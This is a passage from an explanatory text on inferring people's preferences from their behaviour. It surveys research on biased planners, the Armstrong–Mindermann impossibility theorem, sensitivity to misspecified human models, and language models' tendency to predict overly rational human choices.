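Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight biases could make a person's preferences easier to infer if the observer had enough data and the correct model of the bias. The exception was a bias that exaggerates losses relative to gains. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

The frozen lake shows why. Suppose a reward worth 4 points lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward is worth either 1 point or nothing. A rational person always goes around the hole to the larger reward, so an observer learns nothing about the smaller one from their route. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer who knows about this limit can tell from the route whether it has any value. Optimism can help the observer in a similar way. In some squares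 next to a hole, a rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads straight for the larger one.

We can infer preferences from behaviour only if people with different preferences behave differently. People who plan well can act alike despite having different preferences, because the same action is often best for many reward functions.

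Chan and colleagues also tested this with a simulated driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The driver's concern for speed had four possible strengths, all equally likely. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars in every case. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead also merged between them if speed mattered little, but drove off the road to overtake the front car if speed mattered a lot.

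| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the driver's preferences (of a possible 1.39) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

These numbers closely match the information an observer would gain by sorting the four strengths into two groups. Two groups of two give 0.693, and groups of one and three give 0.562. The short-sighted drivers therefore revealed roughly whether speed mattered a lot to them, but no finer detail.

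Random mistakes can be informative too. If one action has a positive value and the alternative is worth nothing, a rational person always takes the first, whatever its value. With β at 1, a Boltzmann person takes it 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 and 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2. An observer who already knew β and watched for long enough could work out the action's value from these frequencies. They would need to know β because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the value.

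Biases can improve inference at a well-chosen strength, but at extreme strengths they often made it worse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from a bias in practice requires a precise model of it. They suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot.

### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already described an observer that considers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person would plan to wait for the larger sum and then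 change their mind on the thirtieth day.

In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. She could have gone to an identical doughnut shop closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers. It does make sense if she failed to foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop.

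Suppose Alice values the doughnuts at 6 and the cafe at 17, k is 1, and she counts delay in steps. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is two steps away and the cafe is five. The doughnuts count as 6 ÷ 3 = 2 and the cafe as 17 ÷ 6 = 2.8, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the cafe is still two steps away and counts as 17 ÷ 3 = 5.7, while the doughnuts now count as 6. Beth's detour takes seven steps, so at the start the cafe counts as 17 ÷ 8 = 2.1, still slightly more than the doughnuts' 2.

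The observer can also use Alice's lapse to estimate how much she values the cafe. With these distances, she would follow this route only if the cafe was worth between 12 and 18 to her. Below 12 she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 18 she would have resisted the second one. If a rational person had walked straight to the cafe, the observer would have learned only that they valued it more than doughnuts, after allowing for the effort of walking.

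A false belief can produce the same route as a temptation. Suppose Beth's detour passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have gone for noodles, thinking the shop was open, and then settled for the cafe. The observer model that Evans and colleagues built allows for both explanations until it has more evidence.

People reason in a similar way. When 120 volunteers knew that Alice or Beth had chosen the cafe before and knew which places were open, they rated explanations based on temptation highest. Another 71 volunteers without this background wrote their own explanations, which more often involved false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop. The observer program ranked the explanations in much the same way, because temptation explains these routes only for a narrow range of preferences.

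In a third test, someone chose doughnuts twice and took a detour to the cafe once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the cafe, while a version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 volunteers, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally agree with the program, but it does show that many of the volunteers did not simply count the choices.

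An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper shows that mistakes about the options can make a robot infer the opposite of what someone wants. It also proves that such mistakes can cancel out on average, but only if the person would make the same choice from the options the robot assumes as from the ones they considered, and the robot is as likely to leave options out as to add them. The shopper does not meet the first condition, because they would have bought the cheaper bag if they had seen it.

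### Why more observations may not help

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans explained how an observer with a wrong model can become more confident in a wrong answer as it collects more data. Their example is a person with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting would only delay it, but this person puts it off until the last day.

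An observer that assumes rationality plus random noise takes each day of waiting as further evidence that the person doesn't care. After six days, it is very confident that finishing the task is worth less to them than the effort. When they do the work, it attributes the whole record to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care. With a discount rate k of 1, putting the work off another day can look attractive every day until the deadline, because today's effort counts in full and tomorrow's counts half. Steinhardt and Evans note that a later deadline would widen the gap between the two observers.

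More data helps an observer choose among the explanations in its model. If the true explanation is not among them, the observer will come to favour whichever one fits the data best, and each further observation of the same kind will multiply the odds in favour of that explanation.

Checking how well the model predicts behaviour may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong might score lower. But if a short cut to the goal appeared, the first model would wrongly predict that the person carries on with the boring work.

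Sometimes a poor fit is a sign that the inference is wrong, as it was in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, where the driver didn't know about the ice. But on the frozen lake, a low value for the far reward fits the short-sighted person's walks perfectly.

Records of behaviour also tend to be short or incomplete. A website can record a student reading course notes every evening, but is less likely to record the exam the student is preparing for. Collecting brief records from many people does not solve this, because two people who act differently today may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

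Even complete data may not be enough to infer what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. The theory that he values smoking would accurately predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations, but it might still be wrong about what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann have proved a general version of this problem.

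### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small model errors can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences, but also found conditions under which they do not.

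The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the settings of a dial. Whatever model the observer uses and whatever actions it has seen, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation but whose preferences are very different from the inferred ones. The squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half of the largest possible.

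A model of how people choose can be almost correct and still lead to a completely wrong inference about what someone prefers. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1, and people who like low settings have a quirk that makes them greatly overrate a tiny range of settings around 1. If the range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so a model that leaves it out is almost correct. But an observer who uses that model and sees one of these people choose exactly 1 will infer that the person likes high settings.

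Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to apply exactly where the observed choices happen to fall. The range must also be so narrow that someone with the quirk would rarely choose a setting inside it.

Their encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × mismatch between actual and assumed behaviour

The mismatch is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the situations the person gets into. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The limit on the squared error is proportional to the mismatch, so halving the limit on the error requires cutting the mismatch to a quarter.

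The limit holds if the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, always curves downwards by at least a certain amount. Such a curve has only one peak, so once an action starts becoming less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Many ordinary biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails. Going up is the best move there when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

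They also assume that only one reward function best fits the person's behaviour. The short-sighted person in the simplified lake example breaks both conditions, because their route is the same whatever the far reward is worth. An observer with a perfect model of this person would avoid a false conclusion, but still could not learn the far reward's true value.

The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful when the person is short-sighted. Hong and colleagues represent short-sightedness by a discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value once for every step of delay. If the observer assumes a factor of 0.98 and the person's is really 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 82 per cent of its value in the model but only 35 per cent for the person. With five possible actions and rewards of up to 4, as in their gridworlds, the formula guarantees only that the mismatch is no more than 1,600,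 even though the squared error in those gridworlds can't exceed 9.

The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three small gridworlds, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Short-sighted people tended to stop at the nearby square. As their behaviour moved further from the observer's model, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew only gradually.

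Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to copy this play and used it in place of a real person. They started with an observer that modeled the player as near-perfect, then gradually mixed more of the copied human play into its model. The observer's error in locating the pad fell as its model became more human.

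This is good evidence that a better model helps, but the researchers could adjust their model directly towards the correct one. A designer usually can't even measure the mismatch in the formula, because it depends on how the model behaves when given the person's true reward function.

The harm that Chan and colleagues found is compatible with these results. They tested large mismatches, such as treating a short-sighted person as a nearly perfect planner. Hong and colleagues showed that the error shrinks as the mismatch does. Both studies assume that the person's way of acting does not change while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that Evans and colleagues assume this too. Hong and colleagues did simulate players at different stages of learning, but each player stayed at one stage.

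### Foresight that changes with the situation

A single planning distance is also a simplification, since people may look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this variation, using recordings from two computer games. In one, 52 people guided a figure across busy roads within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway.

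For each player, their method learns one reward function and four policies that pursue it. When learning the crossing game, the policies add up rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and rely on a rough estimate for everything later. In the highway game, they look 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. Another network then decides how much weight each policy gets in each situation. The table shows how often each kind of model gave the highest probability to the player's actual next action, in episodes that it had not trained on:

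| Model | Crossing roads | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning distance | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of distances, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of distances that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copies actions without learning a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The fairest test of changing foresight compares a mix that changes within each episode with one that stays fixed, because both models use the same four policies. Letting the mix change added 3 percentage points in the crossing game and about 4 on the highway.

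The new method's advantage was especially large in reproducing how often people wait. When Kim and colleagues let the models play the crossing game, the model with unlimited planning stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than the human players did, while the gap for the model with changing foresight was 4.9 points. Near cars, the method gave more weight to shorter planning distances in the crossing game but to longer ones on the highway, where the longer-planning policies braked and changed lanes more.

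The model that copied actions still predicted best. On the highway, players did nothing in about 79 per cent of steps, so always predicting "nothing" would have done as well as copying and better than any model that learned a reward. About 72 per cent of the highway episodes ended in a collision, so players were also taking risks in the game that they would not take on a real road.

A change in foresight is also hard to tell apart from a change in how randomly people choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if players chose more randomly near a vehicle, the method could give a different estimate of their planning distance even though their foresight had not changed. They suggest testing this by putting players under time pressure, which should shorten their planning.

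The model with changing foresight predicted behaviour better, but it inferred similar preferences to the model with unlimited planning. The two models' inferred rewards correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two training runs of the changing-foresight model correlated only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 and 0.87. In both models of the crossing game, the learned reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in every type of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, even where players mostly waited. That is plausible for people who want to cross but are held up by traffic. But the study had no independent measure of what each player wanted, so it can't show that either set of inferred preferences is correct.

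## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

The observers that coped with short-sighted or tempted people all knew which kind of mistake to look for, because a researcher had told them. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without being told. Their observer knows how the world works and exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person can teach it nothing more. They proved that it still cannot work out what the person wants.

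### Three readings of one pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian behaves like this at the side of a road:

| | Phone in pocket | Looking at phone |
|---|---|---|
| Road clear | Crosses | Crosses |
| Car coming | Waits | Crosses |

This table is her whole policy. The obvious explanation is that she wants to cross unhurt, but her planner treats the road as clear whenever she is looking at her phone. She could also be a flawless planner who enjoys stepping in front of cars while looking at her phone and dislikes it at other times. Or she could be indifferent to everything and follow the table out of habit. A robot meant to help her should warn her about the car if she is distracted and leave her alone if she is a thrill-seeker. If she is indifferent, what the robot does doesn't matter to her.

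Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every such case. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. A planner is any rule that assigns a policy to each reward function, so the proof can use one that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. This planner returns the pedestrian's table whether the pedestrian wants to stay safe or to be run over. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

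An observer that excludes a planner because it ignores its input, and so barely counts as a planner, is making an assumption about how people plan that did not come from their behaviour.

The problem also remains if the observer considers every planner. With four situations and two actions, there are 16 possible policies. Suppose the pedestrian wants either to cross unhurt or to be hit. A planner assigns one of the 16 policies to each of these wishes, so there are 256 possible planners. Of these, 16 assign the observed policy to the first wish and 16 assign it to the second (one planner belongs to both groups). If all planners are equally likely, her behaviour does not change the odds between the two wishes.

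This could make a helper do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, there is at least one possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could.

IRL also has milder ambiguities. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even an observer who knows the planner can't rule out "shaping", which moves reward from one moment to another without changing how the person acts. Observing the person in more varied environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward function inferred from sufficiently different environments carries over to new ones, even if the observer can't determine it completely. Varied environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that returns the observed policy can do so in every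 environment.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then give three degenerate pairs, which nobody would accept as an account of a person:

| Planner | Reward function | What happens when a car is coming and she is looking at her phone |
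|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The policy contains "cross", so she crosses |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Crossing earns 1 and waiting 0, so she crosses |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Crossing earns −1 and waiting 0, so she crosses |

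The same reasoning works in the other three situations, so each pair reproduces the whole policy.

All three degenerate pairs are also simple. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, applying the planner to the reward function, to produce the person's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so each is at most a few instructions longer than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour.

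A similar trick reverses any explanation. For example, we can start with the pair in which the pedestrian wants to cross unhurt but overlooks cars. If we negate every reward, she now wants to be hit, but if the planner negates the rewards again before it starts, she behaves as before. This adds only two negations to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved both results, but only for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. The true pair would then be the simplest, but only because the inventor already knew which pair was true. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

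The choice of programming language matters even when explanations differ only slightly in length. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. If the two negations took ten bits, the original pair would start out about a thousand times as likely as its reverse. But in a language whose built-in search looks for the lowest value, the reversed pair might be shorter. No observation could change these odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

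For the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact strength of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that thousands of years of thought have produced no simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

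These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, which is complex too. If people's actions come from wants and a way of pursuing them, describing those may be the shortest way to describe the actions, just as the laws of nature and the starting conditions, though complicated, may be the shortest description of everything that happens. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. The reversed pair would remain a problem, because its proof does not depend on the conjecture.

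Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which only runs the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still combine them, using the indifferent pair in some situations and the reward-seeking pair in the rest.

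### How far the assumed model can be wrong

In practice, an observer assumes a planner, usually the Boltzmann model, and its designer hopes that planner is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from the common models still allow preferences to be inferred correctly. They assumed unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

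An observer who assumes perfect rationality can rely on the inferred rewards only if the person is perfectly rational. With the Boltzmann model, the observer can use any wrong value of β and still rank every policy as the person would, because the error only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. (A wrong β did harm in the kerb example because the observer had only two steps to go on.) If the observer only needs to know which policies are best for the person, the Boltzmann model works even when the person doesn't fit it, as long as in every situation they take every action at least occasionally and the best one most often.

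Random slips are therefore harmless by this standard, but consistent mistakes are not. The pedestrian nearly always crosses in front of cars when she is looking at her phone, so the observer would conclude that crossing then is best for her.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor for delayed rewards. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a nearly correct factor does not guarantee nearly correct preferences. In 2023, they had presumed that it would.

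Their explanation uses three places, which could be an office, a park and a walker's home. She can go straight home, which is worth nothing to her, or go through the park. Reaching the park is worth 1, and walking home from there is worth nothing. Her discount factor is 0.99, but the observer assumes 0.98:

| | Reaching the park | Walking home from the park | Value of the park route at 0.98 | Value of the park route at 0.99 |
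|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative rewards | 197 | −200 | 197 − 196 = 1 | 197 − 198 = −1 |

With the observer's factor, the park route is worth 1 under either set of rewards, so both fit her behaviour equally well. With her real factor, the alternative rewards make the park route worse than going straight home. If the observer settled on the alternative rewards and a robot then planned her walk with the correct factor, it would choose the wrong route. Larger reward values would make the error larger, and the same thing can happen however close the two factors are.

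Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that any wrong discount factor, or any mistake about how actions change the world, can cause an error of about 0.5.

They also proved that very small changes in behaviour can almost reverse the inferred preferences. With β at 1, a walker who prefers one of two paths by 0.002 takes it 50.05 per cent of the time, and a walker with the opposite preference takes that same path 49.95 per cent of the time. A mistake about someone so nearly indifferent would do them little harm. But excluding tiny rewards does not solve the problem, because large rewards can also nearly cancel out, as in the park example.

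These are worst cases. Hardly anyone would gain 197 from reaching a park and lose 200 by leaving it, and an observer that preferred modest rewards would reject that explanation. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single strange pair of reward functions is enough to break their guarantee, and that limiting the possible reward functions could prevent some failures, provided the true one is still included. The experiments by Hong and colleagues, in which the error grew only gradually, are probably closer to ordinary cases. But Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be small for two reward functions that rank policies in opposite ways, and that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which seldom exists.

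### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. The observer cannot learn these assumptions by watching behaviour. People must already share many of them, since they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

We can identify the pedestrian's mistake with two modest assumptions, that taking out her phone does not change what she wants and that she plans sensibly when it is in her pocket. She waits for cars when the phone is in her pocket, so she wants to avoid them, and crossing in front of them while looking at it must be a mistake. If a designer writes such assumptions down, other people can examine and dispute them. Alanqary and colleagues, among others, rely on assumptions of this kind in their models of specific mistakes.

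It is harder to agree about someone like Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, who would keep smoking even if a treatment always worked. Whether he values smoking or is making a mistake depends partly on how one defines a mistake. Assumptions that hold for most people can also fail for atypical people, such as a stunt performer rehearsing a collision.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn a person's biases instead of relying on a designer to specify them. To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program is given the person's goals for some tasks.

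The researchers simulated people walking through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares held rewards or penalties. Some people were perfectly rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, whether or not they foresaw it. Each kind also had a version whose choices included random noise. The program used a neural network to model how people planned. One version trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version had no known rewards, so it started with a network that imitated a perfectly rational person, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

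The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the kinds of people:

| Planner used to infer rewards | People without random noise | People with random noise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
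| Network that learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect rationality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner was clearly better on average than assuming a wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that using a network instead of an exact calculation loses more accuracy than this gains. For a perfectly rational person, the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the network that learned from known rewards scored 87. Their conclusion holds for the people without random noise, including the biased ones, but with noisy people the exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner.

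The results also fit the theorem. When the program had no known rewards and did not start from a rational planner, its score fell to about 3 per cent. Nothing then stopped it from pairing a wrong planner with wrong rewards.

Shah and colleagues warn that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes learning how people behave from cases with known rewards. When those cases involve real people, someone has to supply the rewards, usually by assuming what the people wanted.

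### Speech, gaze and designed tests

Even if the pedestrian says that she hadn't seen the car, the theorem still applies, because speech is also behaviour and, for any reward function, some planner will produce those words. Her statement is evidence only if the observer assumes that people usually describe their wants honestly and accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

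Evidence from gaze depends on the safer assumption that a car she neither saw nor heard cannot have influenced her decision. If the car was silent and a camera shows that she never looked up from her phone, she was not aiming for it.

Looking inside an agent's decision process could reveal more than its behaviour does. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently, and she holds a hand that only one unlikely combination of cards can beat. She stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. An observer who could read her thinking as a computer program could tell which, because the program would contain either a step that calculates the odds from the cards and keeps her in if she is likely to win, or a step that judges Bob's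 manner and keeps her in if she is likely to lose. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards, Bob and winning.

A psychologist can also set a task with known rewards, so that only the planner is unknown. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, studied how to choose such tasks. In their task, the participant chooses a path through a branching diagram with hidden point values and can click to reveal them, losing one point per click. The clicks record which values the participant looked up before deciding.

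Dubey and colleagues simulated participants who planned one, two or three steps ahead and could remember either two or five values. When the diagram had two levels, their program identified the correct combination, out of six, 17 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. With five levels, it was right 88 per cent of the time. An experimenter can therefore learn nothing from a badly chosen test, however carefully they analyse the answers.

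The program knew how the simulated participants made decisions, so real people would be harder to measure. A test like this assumes that participants want the points. Using the results to interpret someone's behaviour on a street also assumes that they plan the same way there as on a screen.

### Why prediction is easier

All three explanations of the pedestrian's behaviour predict that she will step out while looking at her phone, so a car that only has to avoid her should slow down whichever is true.

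Shah and colleagues also tested how well each program in their grid experiments predicted people's moves after the walls had changed position, and found that better inferred rewards did not always bring better predictions. For the perfectly rational person, the program that started without a rational planner predicted 72 per cent of moves, although its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The exact calculation inferred nearly perfect rewards but predicted only 26 per cent of moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, and knowing what someone wants does not reveal which of them they will choose.

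Explanations that fit all the behaviour observed so far can still predict different behaviour in a new situation. Suppose the pedestrian's phone starts to beep when a car approaches. If she was distracted, she will probably stop, but if she enjoys stepping in front of cars, she will carry on. The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving the observer her complete policy, including what she does when the phone beeps, whereas a real observer has seen only part of it.

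Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that such disagreements can arise even when the observer knows the goal and the agent always does what it believes is best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to get the best results for patients. In past data, the first treatment succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. The system then treats patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of cause and effect fit the past data equally well. Under one, the first treatment will now succeed 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Under the other, the first will succeed 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues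 also show when an observer can rule out some choices, which is more likely if the new condition was already common in the past data.

Prediction is also not enough for a system that influences the people it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a manipulative advertisement that gets someone to buy a product. The buyer may have wanted the product, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. The two explanations predict the purchase equally well, but only the second gives the system a reason to stop showing the advertisement.

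## Language models that expect people to be too rational

A language model such as ChatGPT gets its expectations about people from training on text, rather than from a reward function or planner that someone specified for them. Researchers can measure these expectations by describing a decision to the model, asking what a person would choose, and comparing its answers with people's actual choices.

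### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems from a large dataset of choices between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. A gamble's expected value is the average amount it would pay over many plays, so a 50 per cent chance of $10 has an expected value of $5.

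The prompts described two gambling machines and asked which one a person would choose. In one version, the model had to answer at once. In the other, it first reasoned step by step, which gave these results:

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value | Problems in which it picked the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 90% |
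| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 97% |
| Majority of people | – | 0.48 | 74% |

In about a quarter of the problems, most people chose the gamble with the lower expected value, but GPT-4o hardly ever predicted this. So in at least 23 per cent of the problems, it must have been wrong about what most people chose. The percentages follow from the squared errors that Liu and colleagues report.

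Random mistakes can't explain these majorities. If people value only dollars, the Boltzmann model predicts that they will choose the better gamble more than half the time at any β above zero. Chance could produce a narrow majority for the worse gamble, but a clear majority means that many people departed from expected value in the same direction.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a classic pair of questions by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. When people have just been given $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of another $1,000, most take the $500. When they have been given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000, most gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 and $2,000. A predictor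 that uses only the final amounts has to give the same answer to both questions, so it will be wrong about what most people choose in one of them.

The options in these questions have equal expected values. If the gamble on gains paid $1,020 instead, its expected value would be 0.5 × $1,020 = $510. A model that uses expected value to predict choices would then predict that people gamble, but most people would probably still take the certain $500.

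Taking the $500 isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sensible person may dislike risk. Liu and colleagues measured how closely the models' predictions follow expected value, which is a narrower standard than rationality. It is harder to defend switching from the safe option to the gamble when only the description has changed.

The prompts may also have contributed to the result, because they gave the person's goal as maximising the dollars received. Describing the person as a man or woman of a particular age made little difference. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices, its answers moved away from expected value and correlated more strongly with human choices, at 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt described a person.

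Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions with expected value from 0.41 to 0.93, and with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64. However, the average squared error rose from 0.14 to 0.16, probably because the model now gave the same answer every time it was asked about a given gamble. If 65 per cent of people choose a gamble, predicting that everyone will choose it matches the majority but is wrong about the other 35 per cent. When the prompt asked for the percentage of people choosing each gamble, the error fell to 0.12.

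### Agreeing with observers instead of the person observed

Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer people's preferences from their choices. They used 47 choices from an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which observers judged how strongly each choice suggested that someone liked a particular item. For example, taking a bag with one black sweet instead of a bag with four sweets of other colours is strong evidence of liking black sweets, but taking the only bag on offer is no evidence of liking what's in it.

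With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o produced rankings of the choices that correlated at 0.97 with people's. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with inverse planning based on the Boltzmann model. In a harder version that replaced sweets with electric shocks, GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.87 with people's but at no more than 0.74 with those of the rational models. GPT-4o's rankings therefore seem to reflect some of people's habits of interpretation as well as their assumption that others choose sensibly.

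This agreement doesn't show whether the interpretation is right. If someone, like the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts, grabbed the bag with the black sweet without looking into the other bag, GPT-4o and a human observer would probably both misread the choice. The test can't detect such errors because it compares the model with other observers, not with the person who chose.

A company could make the same mistake when it trains a model on people's ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that ratings may reflect how raters expect people to behave. Training on such ratings could then make a model's account of a person more convincing without making it more accurate.

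Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices between the gambles, so it is unclear whether a human observer would have done better than GPT-4o. They cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really were. Human observers probably make the same kind of error as GPT-4o, but theirs may be smaller.

### The guessing game

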